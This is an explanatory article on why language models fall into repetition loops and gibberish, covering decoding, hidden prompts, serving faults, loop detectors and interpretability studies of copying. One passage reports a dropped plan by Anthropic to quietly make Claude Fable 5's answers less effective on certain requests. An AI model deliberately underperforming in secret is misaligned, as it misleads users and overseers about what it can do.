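# Repetition loops and meaningless output in large language models: how to find the cause and judge whether a hidden change is to blame

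## How a model writes text, and where that process can be changed

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The result usually reads as ordinary prose or working code, but sometimes the model repeats a phrase until it reaches its length limit, counts upward for no reason, or strings real words together without meaning. Researchers call this text degeneration. It can come from a developer's choice of setting, the model's training, or the software that runs the model. Companies also give their models instructions that users never see, so people who get such output often suspect that the company has secretly changed something.

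Adam Finlayson, a software developer, had that suspicion about Perplexity, an AI search service. He asked it, "What are the strategic interests of the South China Sea?" It answered, then added thousands of words of dialogue in which a "Human" and an "Artificial Intelligence" congratulated each other, with small variations, on upholding the rules-based international order. 404 Media, in *A Question About Disputed South China Sea*, interpreted the text as a sign of hidden coaching. Finlayson guessed that Perplexity had exposed machine-written training data, and he also assumed that the company or a supplier was feeding the model input designed to steer it on sensitive topics. Perplexity's spokesperson called it "a one-off bug" and suggested that instructions in Finlayson's own profile might have caused it, but 404 Media checked the profile and found nothing that would explain it. Each of these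 explanations (training data, hidden input, the user's own instructions and a software bug) places the fault at a different point in the process that turns a question into text.

### One step of generation

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The model's entire input at a given moment, including its own answer so far, is a single sequence of tokens called the context. The network passes the context through a stack of layers. The layers use weights, which are numbers set during training and normally fixed afterward, to compute intermediate numbers called activations, which differ with every input. After the last layer, the network outputs a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

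A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If z_i is the logit of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature, then

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the gaps between logits matter. At a temperature of 1, a token whose logit is one point ahead of another's is about 2.7 times as likely; at 0.5 it is about 7.4 times as likely. Lowering the temperature therefore helps whichever token already leads.

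Suppose the context ends with "The main reason is cost. The main reason is cost." and the vocabulary has only four tokens, with logits invented for this example. The token "The" would begin a third copy of the sentence. The end-of-text token adds no visible text and makes the software stop.

| Next token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-k = 2 | T = 1, top-p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
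| The | 3 | 64.4% | 86.5% | 45.5% | 73.1% | 66.5% |
| But | 2 | 23.7% | 11.7% | 27.6% | 26.9% | 24.5% |
| Other | 1 | 8.7% | 1.6% | 16.7% | 0% | 9.0% |
| end-of-text | 0 | 3.2% | 0.2% | 10.2% | 0% | 0% |

A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit, here "The". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and developers often trim the list before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach p. (*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a paper on stopping loops during decoding, credits top-k to Fan and colleagues in 2018 and top-p to Holtzman and colleagues in 2019.) The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. With p at 0.9, "The" and "But" together reach only 88.1%,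 so "Other" stays in. With p at 0.6, only "The" would remain, and sampling would give the same result as greedy decoding. Both cut-offs in the table also remove the end-of-text token, so the model could not stop at this step.

The software appends the chosen token to the context and repeats the step. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about building language models, points out in a guide to debugging loops that nothing in this cycle checks whole paragraphs for repetition, and that a context that already contains a repeated phrase may make another copy even more likely.

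*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) tested how much a few token choices affect repetition in pruned models, which have been shrunk by removing weights. Researchers generated 1,000 sequences and found the point where each loop began. They changed only the first two tokens there, choosing alternatives from the model's two most likely candidates, and let the model continue. With sampling, this cut the share of repetitive outputs from 5.9% to 0.7%. With greedy decoding, the share dropped from 26.6% to 10.8%. The greedy result is better evidence that the edit made the difference, because greedy decoding from the same context should produce the same loop again, while a second random sample might have escaped the loop without any edit.

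Generation ends when the decoding rule picks an end-of-text or end-of-turn token, or when the output reaches a maximum length. A loop that never produces one of these tokens runs to that maximum. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer reported that this happened to 3–5% of requests when the team sent more than 100 prompts at once. The model used up limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens on repetitive checking, and the interface returned the unfinished reasoning, normally kept separate, as the final answer.

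### Text the user does not see

Like reasoning, the system prompt is a part of the context that users may never see. It is a set of instructions that a company or developer places before the conversation to specify how the model should behave. Much of it is mundane. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude, for instance, has included a notice about the suspension of two Claude models in June 2026, because the model's training data ended before those events (quoted in Willison, *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*).

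A model's context can include text that the developer didn't write, even when the developer calls the model through its API (the interface that lets one program use another) and supplies the system prompt. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) sent GPT-5 the words "current date" and got the right date back. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, he got the right date in French. A model's weights can't track the current date, so the date must have reached GPT-5 as text that Willison hadn't written.

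Software can also insert text partway through a task. OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI has a mode that keeps the model working toward a goal. According to Willison, this mode works mainly by injecting two prompts at the end of a turn. OpenAI also offers developers an experimental setting, off by default, that periodically reminds the model of the time. Some unseen text comes from the developer's own files. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in files it can read, and recommends auditing them.

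A model receives each conversation as a single sequence of tokens, so the software uses a chat template to wrap each message in special tokens that mark who is speaking and where a turn begins and ends. A chat model learns one particular set of these markers in training. Raschka warns that the model can go on writing both sides of the conversation indefinitely if the software omits the marker that opens the assistant's turn or uses the wrong token to close a turn.

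Finlayson's output consisted of two labelled speakers taking turns for thousands of words. A fault in the template or the stopping logic could have produced this without any hidden instructions about the South China Sea. Such instructions remain possible, and they might explain why the answer mentioned freedom of navigation eight times in five paragraphs, as 404 Media noticed, but the loop is weak evidence for them. Finding out would require examining the exact tokens that went into the model, which Finlayson could not access.

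### Five places where a change or fault can enter

The process has five places where someone can alter it or where it can break.

The *prompt* is all the text that the model receives, including the template and any text the user can't see. A provider can add an instruction to it, and faulty code can assemble it wrongly.

An operator can change a model's *activations* while it runs. Adding a steering vector, which is a direction in the space of activations, can shift the model's behaviour without changing the prompt. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes directions that correspond to personality traits. Researchers can use these directions to monitor a model as well as to control it.

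The *weights* change when a company trains the model further or compresses it. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) is further training that changes or adds only a small set of weights, which makes it practical to keep several variants of one model and switch between them.

*Decoding* covers the rule for picking tokens and all its settings.

The *serving system* is the software and hardware that run everything else. Raschka lists errors in generation code that can make a working model loop, such as appending the whole answer to the context again instead of just the new token, or reading the logits at the wrong position.

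A hidden change is an alteration to the prompt, activations, weights or decoding that the provider does not show the user. A serving fault is an error in the serving system. Companies often say only that there was a bug, which could mean a mistake in any of these five places. Perplexity called Finlayson's loop a bug, and xAI used the same word for the gibberish that its chatbot Grok sent to users in August 2026, according to OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026).

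The checks an investigator can run depend mostly on how they access the model. Open weights are model files that a developer has published for others to download and run.

| Place | User of a chat application | Developer with API access | Someone running open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Their own messages, and the system prompt if the company publishes it | Everything they send, but not what the provider adds | Every token |
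| Activations | Nothing | Nothing | Every layer, to read or to change |
| Weights | Nothing beyond the model's advertised name | Nothing beyond the model name they request | The files themselves |
| Decoding | Usually nothing | The settings, on models that still accept them | The rule and every setting |
| Serving system | Only the symptoms | Token counts, error messages, repeated runs | All the software, and the machine if they own it |

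Developers with API access can now change fewer decoding settings. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommended leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warned that a lower value might cause looping, so temperature was an obvious setting to check when a model looped. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, and it plans to reject requests that contain them. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* repeats the instruction to remove them. OpenAI tells developers to drop temperature and top-p from GPT-6 requests whenever reasoning is on, and developers cannot turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra. The AWS documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* permits a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.99 and no top-k for Anthropic's model of that name.

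On these models, a developer's own bad setting is no longer a likely cause. Developers can also no longer test whether changing the temperature stops a loop. OpenAI's rules for reasoning requests exclude log-probabilities, which would show how strongly the model favoured each token. Google no longer accepts requests that end with a partly written answer, so a developer cannot restart a Gemini model from the exact point where a loop began.

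Counting output tokens and rerunning the same prompt are still useful tests. In *Regression*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that the model's opening reply appeared twice in about 12% of an application's conversations, and argued that the display was not at fault. The bills supported this. Normal opening replies used about 77–93 output tokens and doubled ones about 130–258, so the model had generated the second copy. Thirty runs of the same prompt on GPT-5.5 gave 20 exact duplicates and 6 partial ones. Such evidence rules out the developer's display code, but it doesn't show why the model wrote the text twice. The cause could be in the weights, the serving system or text that the provider had added.

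Someone running a model with open weights can also edit the weights. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) traced loops to candidate components inside several models and edited the weights there, keeping the decoding settings neutral. Only the company behind a closed model can try this on it.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* distinguishes commitments that a company trains into a model from interventions it makes while the model is running. It argues that companies should take guarantees about the running system as seriously as their published specifications for how a model should behave. The distinction matters to an investigator because a provider can intervene on only some requests, so a test that finds nothing may never have triggered the intervention.

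### Degenerate output and functional error

Degenerate output is text that has stopped serving the request because it repeats itself, keeps counting or means nothing. McNeal (2026), in *Amazon Alexa won't stop saying 'lalala' and users are creeped out*, described reports from users in the autumn of 2026 that Amazon's voice assistant Alexa got stuck on the word "la" and repeated it for several minutes. Anyone can recognise such output, but that does not identify its cause. A voice assistant also contains speech software, so the repeated syllable may not have come from a language model. Even when a language model is clearly responsible, *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that read scanned documents, cautions that degeneration has no single root cause and that decoding alone does not explain it.

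A functional error is a fluent, well-formed answer that is wrong, or worse than the model could give. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) describes a case from September 2026 in which a content creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". It answered three, spelled the word out correctly, and kept answering three despite repeated corrections. The chatbot had also presented itself as running on GPT-6. According to Landymore, an OpenAI employee replied that voice mode was using an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to stronger models but had not done so in this case. Husk could not have known this from the conversation.

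Functional errors are harder to investigate because each answer looks normal. For weeks in the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had quietly become worse, and some speculated that Anthropic had scaled it back to save computing power. Anthropic denied making any changes to redirect computing resources to other projects, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). That denial doesn't rule out changes made for other reasons. To test the complaint, a user would have needed to compare new answers with earlier ones to the same tasks.

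A provider that wanted to weaken a model secretly would have good reason to introduce errors into otherwise readable answers, since users would notice a page of repeated words. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) describes Anthropic's plan to limit Claude Fable 5 invisibly on certain requests by making its answers less effective, but not broken. Anthropic dropped the plan after researchers protested.

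## Describing the failure and measuring how often it happens

Users describe very different failures with words like "glitch" and "gibberish". Output that repeats one sentence needs a different investigation from output that repeatedly expresses doubt about the same fact, so the first step is to record the output and classify it.

The record should include the raw text, the number of output tokens and the reason that generation stopped, because the display alone can be misleading. Many programs renumber lists automatically, so a list with "1." on every line of the raw text may appear on screen as 1, 2, 3. Other loops leave almost nothing visible on screen. *Engineering Insights Failure Modes That Break VLM Powered OCR in Production*, a post by the document-reading software company LlamaIndex, describes models that got stuck writing spaces, tabs and newlines, including 500 lines of empty space.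 A high token count with very little visible text would reveal such a loop.

### Kinds of degenerate output

| Kind | Example | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim loop | "The main reason is cost. The main reason is cost. The main reason is cost." | The same sequence of tokens returns unchanged |
| List collapse | "48. Volans 49. Volans 50. Volans" | The numbering continues while the entries become the same |
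| Counting sequence | "Step 48 is complete. Step 49 is complete. Step 50 is complete." | Only the number changes, and the count serves no purpose |
| Self-correction loop | "It was 1994. No, 1995. Wait, let me check. Perhaps 1994 after all." | The model returns to the same doubt in new words and never settles it |
| Word salad | "Harbour the quickly of seven lantern agreed beneath" | Real words stand in an order that carries no meaning |
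| Stray tokens from another script | "The committee approved the бюджет on Tuesday." | Characters appear in a script that the request gives no reason to use |

Only the Volans entries come from a real model.

Some outputs pass through several kinds of failure. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis and colleagues describe a run in which Gemma 4 31B, one of Google's open-weight models, used thousands of tokens on the title of a single episode of the television series *The Wire*. The model wrote "I am looping" and carried on. Some self-correction loops like this one shrank to a short phrase that repeated exactly, while others kept producing new wording until they reached the length limit. If a loop ended in exact repetition, an investigator who read only the last page would record a verbatim loop and miss the self-correction that came before it.

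Words such as "Wait" are weak evidence of a self-correction loop. Liquid AI, which develops small language models, counted which tokens most often began loops in an early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B model. The most common was "the", which began 11% of the loops. The rest of the top five were "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But", which together began only about 13%.

Loops made of digits need a closer look, because they can be verbatim loops or counting sequences. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) separates numerical loops from loops of whole statements. Most of the numerical loops repeated the same digits, so they count as verbatim loops. Numerical loops appeared in every type of model tested, while statement loops appeared mainly in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. A statement loop is therefore more surprising in a model not trained to do this. *Code Copycat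 Conundrum* (2025) identified 20 patterns of repetition in code written by models. They include endless strings of random digits, which are closer to word salad because they have no repeated unit.

Word salad and stray tokens require some judgement. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020) found that sampling from a model's full distribution, without first removing unlikely tokens, led to incoherent gibberish. A single foreign word is a much milder failure. In the table's example, "бюджет" is Russian for "budget", so the sentence still makes sense and the answer may still be useful. A short program can find stray characters by checking each character's script, but it will also flag names, quotations and Greek letters in formulas.

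### The constellations output

The Volans list came from Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest of the four Gemma 4 models that Lazaridis and colleagues tested. They asked it to list all 88 modern constellations alphabetically, giving only the Latin names. With reasoning turned off, the model wrote 47 mostly correct entries, ending with Virgo. It then gave Volans for entries 48 through 88.

The list had already gone wrong before the model reached Virgo. In the correct alphabetical list, Virgo is number 86, Volans is 87 and Vulpecula is 88. The model had written only 46 entries before Virgo, so it must have left out at least 39 of the 85 constellations that belong there. After Virgo, it had 41 numbers to fill and only two correct names left. The first Volans correctly followed Virgo, so the list collapse strictly begins at entry 49.

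The omissions were functional errors, and a reader checking only for repetition would have missed them. They may also have contributed to the collapse, since the model could reach 88 names only by repeating some, inventing some or going back to those it had skipped. But it could also have written Vulpecula and stopped at 49, so the shortage of names doesn't fully explain the repetition.

### How a loop detector works

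Researchers write programs to find loops because thousands of outputs are too many to read by hand. Lazaridis and colleagues built a detector with two rules.

The *token rule* detects verbatim loops, in which the same sequence of 5–40 tokens occurs at least three times in a row at the end of the output. A single token repeated 15 times also counts, because it forms a five-token sequence three times over.

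The *line rule* finds list collapse. The program removes list markers such as "48.", converts the text to lower case and evens out the spacing, then looks for at least four identical lines in a row. In the constellations output, the changing numbers prevent the token rule from detecting the repetition, but the line rule can detect it once the model writes entry 51.

The researchers checked the detector against human judgement on 81 outputs, which reviewers read without seeing the detector's result. The first two judgements agreed on 69 outputs, and a third settled the other 12. By these judgements, 44 outputs contained repetition.

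| | People found repetition | People found none |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flagged the output | 36 | 5 |
| Detector did not flag it | 8 | 32 |

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that contain repetition, here 36 of 41, or 0.878. Recall is the share of repetitive outputs that the detector finds, here 36 of 44, or 0.818.

All eight misses contained long blocks that either exceeded the 40-token maximum or changed a little with each repetition. *DharmaOCR* includes an example of a loop that would probably be missed for the same reason. A model reading a Portuguese financial statement repeated a block of six different lines, each with its own figures. The block is almost certainly longer than 40 tokens. One line appears twice in succession, but the line rule needs four identical lines in a row.

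The precision measured in the audit doesn't apply to ordinary traffic. More than half of the audited outputs contained repetition, because the researchers chose the sample partly based on the detector's results. If 50 of 1,000 ordinary outputs were repetitive and the audit's error rates still held, the detector would find about 41 of the 50 but wrongly flag about 128 of the other 950. Only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate may well be lower on text with fewer lists. Even so, anyone reporting a loop rate should read a sample of both the flagged and unflagged outputs.

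Other detectors involve different trade-offs. vLLM, open-source software for running language models, has a built-in check that lets the operator set the pattern length and the number of repeats. According to vLLM's *sampling params*, this check looks for repeating patterns of tokens, so it should find verbatim loops but not the Volans list. Researchers studying loops in mathematical reasoning have looked for repeated sequences of 30 tokens, long enough to exclude most stock phrases. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics*, searched the whole output for the shortest sequence whose copies cover more than half of it. Their method can find much longer patterns than the token rule, but it misses a loop that starts after the midpoint.

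Self-correction loops require a looser comparison. *Pangu Embedded* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model, describes a detector that compares recent stretches of text and flags them if they are similar enough. The researchers had seen repeated characters less often than endless loops of sentences and paragraphs. When the detector fires, the software adds a passage to the context, worded as if the model had decided to check its own answer for repetition. Such a passage in an output may therefore have been written by the software, not the model.

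### Finding sequences in which only the number changes

Exact matching misses a counting sequence such as "Step 48 is complete. Step 49 is complete." because the number changes each time. Removing list markers doesn't help, because the number is inside the sentence.

Replacing every number with a placeholder before searching for repetition lets an ordinary detector match sentences that differ only in their numbers. "Step 9 is complete." and "Step 10 is complete." both become "Step # is complete." One placeholder should stand for the whole number, because replacing each digit separately would produce "Step #" and "Step ##", which don't match.

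| Repeated lines | Exact match | After removing list markers | After replacing numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The main reason is cost." | Found | Found | Found |
| "48. Volans", "49. Volans" | Missed | Found | Found |
| "Step 48 is complete.", "Step 49 is complete." | Missed | Missed | Found |
| "No, 1995.", "Wait, perhaps 1994." | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Running the checks in this order also helps to classify the output. If the lines match only after the numbers are removed, the investigator should check whether the original numbers rise by a constant step. An endless string of random digits needs a separate check, because replacing the whole number with a placeholder reduces it to a single "#". Replacing each digit separately produces a long run of "#", which is easy to find.

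### Repetition that belongs in the answer

Placeholders also make false alarms more likely. A price list or a bus timetable may consist of lines that differ only in their numbers, and a user who asks for the numbers from 1 to 200 should get them. Whether repetition is degenerate depends on the request, and a detector that checks only the output cannot take the request into account.

Even without placeholders, the line rule can flag good text. Many songs repeat a line four times in the chorus. Deeply nested code often ends with four or more lines that contain only a closing bracket, and these become identical once the program standardizes the spacing. The token rule can wrongly flag repeating decimals, such as 0.142857142857... for one seventh.

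Lazaridis and colleagues found a false alarm of this kind in their own results. Gemma 4 31B sometimes checked its list of constellations by going through the alphabet and wrote "(none)" for each of W, X, Y and Z, which produced exactly enough matching lines (four) to trigger the line rule. In eight runs, the detector reported a list collapse although the model went on to give a complete list of 88 and stopped normally. Similar checking caused four of the five false alarms in the audit, where the verification lines had no content left after the program cleaned them up. The fifth came from a long row of separator characters.

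Tools that try to prevent loops also have to allow some repetition. The method in *Don't Repeat Yourself* penalises a token only if it would continue an exact copy of earlier text, and it exempts chat templates and formatting tokens, which have to repeat.

Loops are especially hard to spot in tables because they can begin partway through a real one. In another example from *DharmaOCR*, a model transcribing antibiotic test results copied several rows of figures, then filled the cefotaxime row with hundreds of cells alternating between "2" and "1". The first few cells look plausible, but the header has only 11 concentrations, so counting the cells in each row would expose the loop well before the end.

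### A loop or a long answer cut off by the limit

Most interfaces report why generation stopped. "Stop" usually means the model produced its end token, and "length" means it reached the token limit. A loop often ends with "length", but so does a good answer that needed more tokens.

Counting every "length" stop as a loop can give a much higher rate than counting only detected loops. Lazaridis and colleagues ran Gemma 4 26B, with reasoning on, 48 times on six list prompts with a limit of 1,536 tokens. Only 8 runs ended naturally, and the detector flagged 5 loops, so at least 35 runs reached the limit without a detected loop. The first method would give a rate of 83%, and the second gives 10%. The true rate could lie anywhere between those figures, because some of the 35 may have been self-correction loops that the detector could not recognise.

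For this reason, *DharmaOCR* counts an output as degenerate only if it reaches the limit and also contains repeated text. This excludes long pages that the limit cut off, repetitive pages that ended normally, and loops that the model escaped. For example, the doubled opening replies reported on OpenAI's developer forum would not count, because each stopped after the second copy.

If it is unclear why an output was cut off, the investigator can read the last few hundred tokens to see whether they add anything new, then run the prompt again with a higher limit. A long answer should finish if the limit is high enough, but a loop probably won't. In edited versions of the two larger Gemma models, raising the limit from about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens neither worsened nor resolved the self-correction loops.

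### What a loop rate depends on

A loop rate is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used. Gemma 4 E2B looped in 7 of 8 runs (87.5%) on the constellations prompt with reasoning off, but in only 13 of 128 runs (about 10%) over all eight list prompts, with and without reasoning. *Circular Reasoning* reports a similar gap for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight reasoning model. The model looped on 3.3% of problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics contest and 2.5% of questions from SuperGPQA, a broad test of academic knowledge, but on 29.3% of LoopBench, a set designed to provoke loops. A rate from a set like LoopBench is useful for comparing models, but it can't be used to predict how often an ordinary user will see a loop.

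The output length limit also affects which failures appear. Lazaridis and colleagues saw long self-correction loops mainly after they raised the limit to between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. At those limits, they did 48 runs of the unedited Gemma 4 26B on the three prompts most likely to cause failures. Of these runs, 17 ended in a verbatim loop, 17 were still self-correcting at the limit, and 14 finished normally. Counting only verbatim loops would have missed half of the 34 failures.

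Changing the detector can change the rate even when the outputs stay the same. The same researchers ran their own detector and Liquid AI's, which looks for repeated spans of text, on 400 answers from Qwen3.5-4B. Liquid AI's flagged 181 answers (45%), and theirs flagged 74 (18.5%). In the audit of 81 Gemma outputs, however, Liquid AI's detector flagged fewer than theirs, 27 against 41, and missed 12 list collapses. Neither detector is consistently stricter, so a rate from one can't be converted into a rate from the other. Comparisons between two models, or of one model before and after a suspected change, need the same detector, prompts, settings and limit throughout, and enough runs to separate a real difference from chance.

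A model can also have a low loop rate and still perform poorly. On the 496 pages of the *DharmaOCR* test, an untuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B looped on only three pages (0.6%), but its transcriptions scored 0.549 out of 1. After further training on documents, its score rose to 0.819 and its loop rate to 3.2%. Dharma-AI's *Direct Preference Optimization Beyond Chatbots* suggests that the untuned model rarely looped because it was not producing the long, structured transcriptions in which loops occur. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model and a difference of 13 pages.

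### What loops cost in production

Besides wasting tokens, a loop leaves the server less memory for processing other requests at the same time. While a model is writing, the server keeps data in the graphics processor's memory for every token in the sequence, so a request that loops until it reaches the token limit takes up more and more of that memory.

*DharmaOCR* measured this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three batches of documents. The server handled up to 30 requests at once and allowed each up to 8,192 output tokens. People checked the requests that reached this limit to confirm which were loops. The researchers then estimated how long each batch would have taken if every loop had lasted as long as an average healthy request. They also compared healthy requests that ran alongside a loop with those that did not.

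| Batch | Actual time | Estimated time without loops | Time saved | Average healthy request, no loop running | Average healthy request, loop running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.7 min | 19.5 min | 10.1% | 54.6 s | 73.2 s |
| 2 | 11.2 min | 10.8 min | 3.6% | 30.8 s | 52.8 s |
| 3 | 7.3 min | 4.2 min | 42.5% | 9.9 s | 11.4 s |

The figure for the third batch has circulated in a misleading form. Dharma-AI, the company behind the research, published an article about loops on the blog of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in May 2026. A summary on daily.dev reports that fewer than 3% of requests "inflated" the total time by over 42%. In the paper, 42.5% is the share of the actual time that would disappear without the loops, which means the loops increased the total time by about 74% over the loop-free estimate. The third batch also had the worst result of the three, and the effect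 in the other two was far smaller.

The third batch used so much server time because the server ran only loops for nearly three minutes after all the healthy requests had finished. In a batch that lasted several hours, an extra three minutes would hardly matter.

Healthy requests slowed by between 15% and 71%. Memory pressure is a likely cause, but the comparison may exaggerate the effect because a long request is more likely to overlap with a loop than a short one. A fairer test would run the same documents twice, once with the looping pages and once without.

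## Why repeated text makes more repetition likely

A loop can begin by chance, for instance when sampling picks a token that starts a second copy of a sentence. It then tends to continue because each repetition in the context raises the continuation probability, which is the probability the model gives to the loop's next token. This effect is called self-reinforcement. It happens in unaltered models, so an investigator who suspects a hidden change should pay more attention to how a loop started than to how long it lasted.

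### Measuring self-reinforcement

Xu, Liu and colleagues measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022). They repeated a sentence up to 100 times, fed the text to a model and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. In "I love oranges. I love oranges.", for example, they compared the probability of the second "oranges" with that of the first. Both follow "I love", but the second also has a complete copy of the sentence before it.

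The model had 750 million weights and was trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of over 100 million words from Wikipedia. The researchers tested 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. In each group, more than 90% of tokens became more likely after one earlier copy. With further copies, the average probability kept rising and then levelled off, as did the share of tokens that had become the model's most likely next token, the one greedy decoding would pick.

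Even the random strings became more likely with each copy, so the effect doesn't depend on the text making sense. It was stronger for sentences with a higher initial probability. Greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences, which helps explain why it loops so easily.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned copying as a shortcut and applies it too widely. Names and set phrases recur throughout long documents, so copying them is often the best way to predict the next word. But the model can't have learned to repeat whole sentences simply by imitating people, because consecutive repeated sentences make up only 0.02% of Wikitext-103. The experiment cannot show why a model writes the first copy, because the researchers supplied it.

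They also developed a remedy called DITTO, which continues a model's training on a mixture of ordinary text and artificially repeated sentences. For each token in a repeated sentence, the training minimises

loss = −log(1 − |p_n − λ p_(n−1)|)

where p_n is the token's probability in copy n and λ is a number that the researchers choose. The loss is zero when p_n equals λ times the previous probability. With λ at 0.5, a token that had a probability of 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after that.

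Under greedy decoding, DITTO reduced the share of duplicate sentences from 14.5% to 2.85%, and the model became slightly better at predicting ordinary text. An older method, which trains the model to avoid words it has already used, cut duplicates further, to 0.05%. But when the researchers gave that model repeated sentences, the continuation probability still rose with each copy, whereas under DITTO it fell. A model can therefore have a low loop rate and still be prone to self-reinforcement. Such a model might seldom loop until something, such as a faulty chat template, puts repeated text into its context.

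### Heads that copy what came next last time

Xu and colleagues left open which parts of the network cause the effect. Each layer of a typical language model has two parts, and the first consists of attention heads. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one:

weight_i = softmax(q · k_i / √d)

output = Σ_i weight_i v_i

The head computes the query q, a list of d numbers, from the current token, and the key k_i and value v_i from token i. The better a token's key matches the query, the more its value contributes to the output.

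Some attention heads, called induction heads, find earlier occurrences of the current token and make the tokens that followed them more likely to come next. *Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024) illustrates this with the sequence "a b c d e c d e c d e", where the expected next token is "c". The table shows the sequence as it grows.

| Text so far | Last token | Its earlier positions | What followed | Token promoted |
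|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b c d e | e | None | Nothing to copy | None |
| a b c d e c | c | 3 | d | d |
| a b c d e c d | d | 4 | e | e |
| a b c d e c d e | e | 5 | c | c |
| a b c d e c d e c d e | e | 5 and 8 | c both times | c |

The head can do this because another head, in an earlier layer, has added information about the previous token to each position. The "c" at position 6 therefore includes information about the "e" at position 5, so its key matches a query from a later "e".

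Each cycle adds another match, and all the matches inside the loop are followed by the same token. A head's attention weights add up to one, so extra matches also leave less weight for text outside the loop. This probably explains part of the rise that Xu and colleagues measured.

### How a model might keep counting

Copying alone cannot produce "Step 48 is complete. Step 49 is complete. Step 50 is complete." because the number has to change. In *Successor Heads*, Gould and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that promote the next item in an ordered series, such as the next number, or "Tuesday" after "Monday". These heads appeared in several model families, in models with 31 million to 12 billion weights. The researchers also found features that represent a number's last digit, and they could change what a head promoted by editing those features.

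Continuing a counting sequence may require both kinds of head. After the word "Step", an induction head would promote 48 and 49, the numbers that followed "Step" before, while a successor head would promote 50. Induction heads could then supply "is complete" after the number. List collapse might work similarly, with successor heads continuing the numbering while induction heads copy the entry.

These explanations are inferences, because Gould and colleagues studied ordinary sequences rather than runaway counting, and the experiments on self-reinforcement used exact copies. Researchers could test the explanations directly by giving a model more and more lines of the "Step" text and recording the probabilities of the next number and of the end-of-text token. They could then switch off the successor heads. If the model began to repeat "Step 49 is complete" instead of moving on to 50, that would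 be good evidence that these heads drive the count.

### Neurons and features that promote repetition

The second part of each layer is a feed-forward network, made up of thousands of neurons that each produce one number. Hiraoka and Inui searched for neurons that become more active when text starts to repeat. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with roughly 2 to 3 billion weights. They compared each neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before the second copy began with its average over the next 30. A small number of neurons showed clearly larger increases than the rest, and the strongest became more active as the loop went on. Most of these repetition neurons were in the last layer, with a smaller group near the middle.

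The researchers then switched the neurons off in 100 new looping texts per model, starting where the repetition began. This removed the loop in up to 25% of the texts, or 35% with the best settings, and worked better than switching off random neurons. They concluded that these neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem and did not explain the rest. The true share could be higher if other neurons take over when these are off.

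Making the neurons more active had the opposite effect. In one text about kitchen sinks, the model finished its current sentence and then began copying sentences from before the researchers intervened. This suggests that the neurons promote copying in general, not particular words. Activating random neurons also caused many loops, though fewer. Disturbing a model's activations can therefore start a loop even if the disturbance isn't aimed at repetition.

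Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a list of thousands:

activations ≈ b + Σ_i f_i W_i

W_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is its strength (zero for most features at any moment), and b is a constant. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, used this method to look for repetition features in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They strengthened one feature at a time and measured how often words recurred in the output, on a scale from 0 to 1. They classed a feature as a repetition feature if the score was at least 0.4.

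These are the scores for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Change to the activations | Questions asking for a list | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Other features strengthened | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Repetition features strengthened | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Repetition features switched off | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The contrast between the two middle rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had already excluded from the comparison group any features that increased repetition when strengthened. Switching features off is a more independent test, and it reduced repetition mainly on the list questions, where there was more to reduce. The score also includes ordinary reuse of words, so a fall from 0.25 to 0.18 doesn't mean that 7% of the outputs stopped looping.

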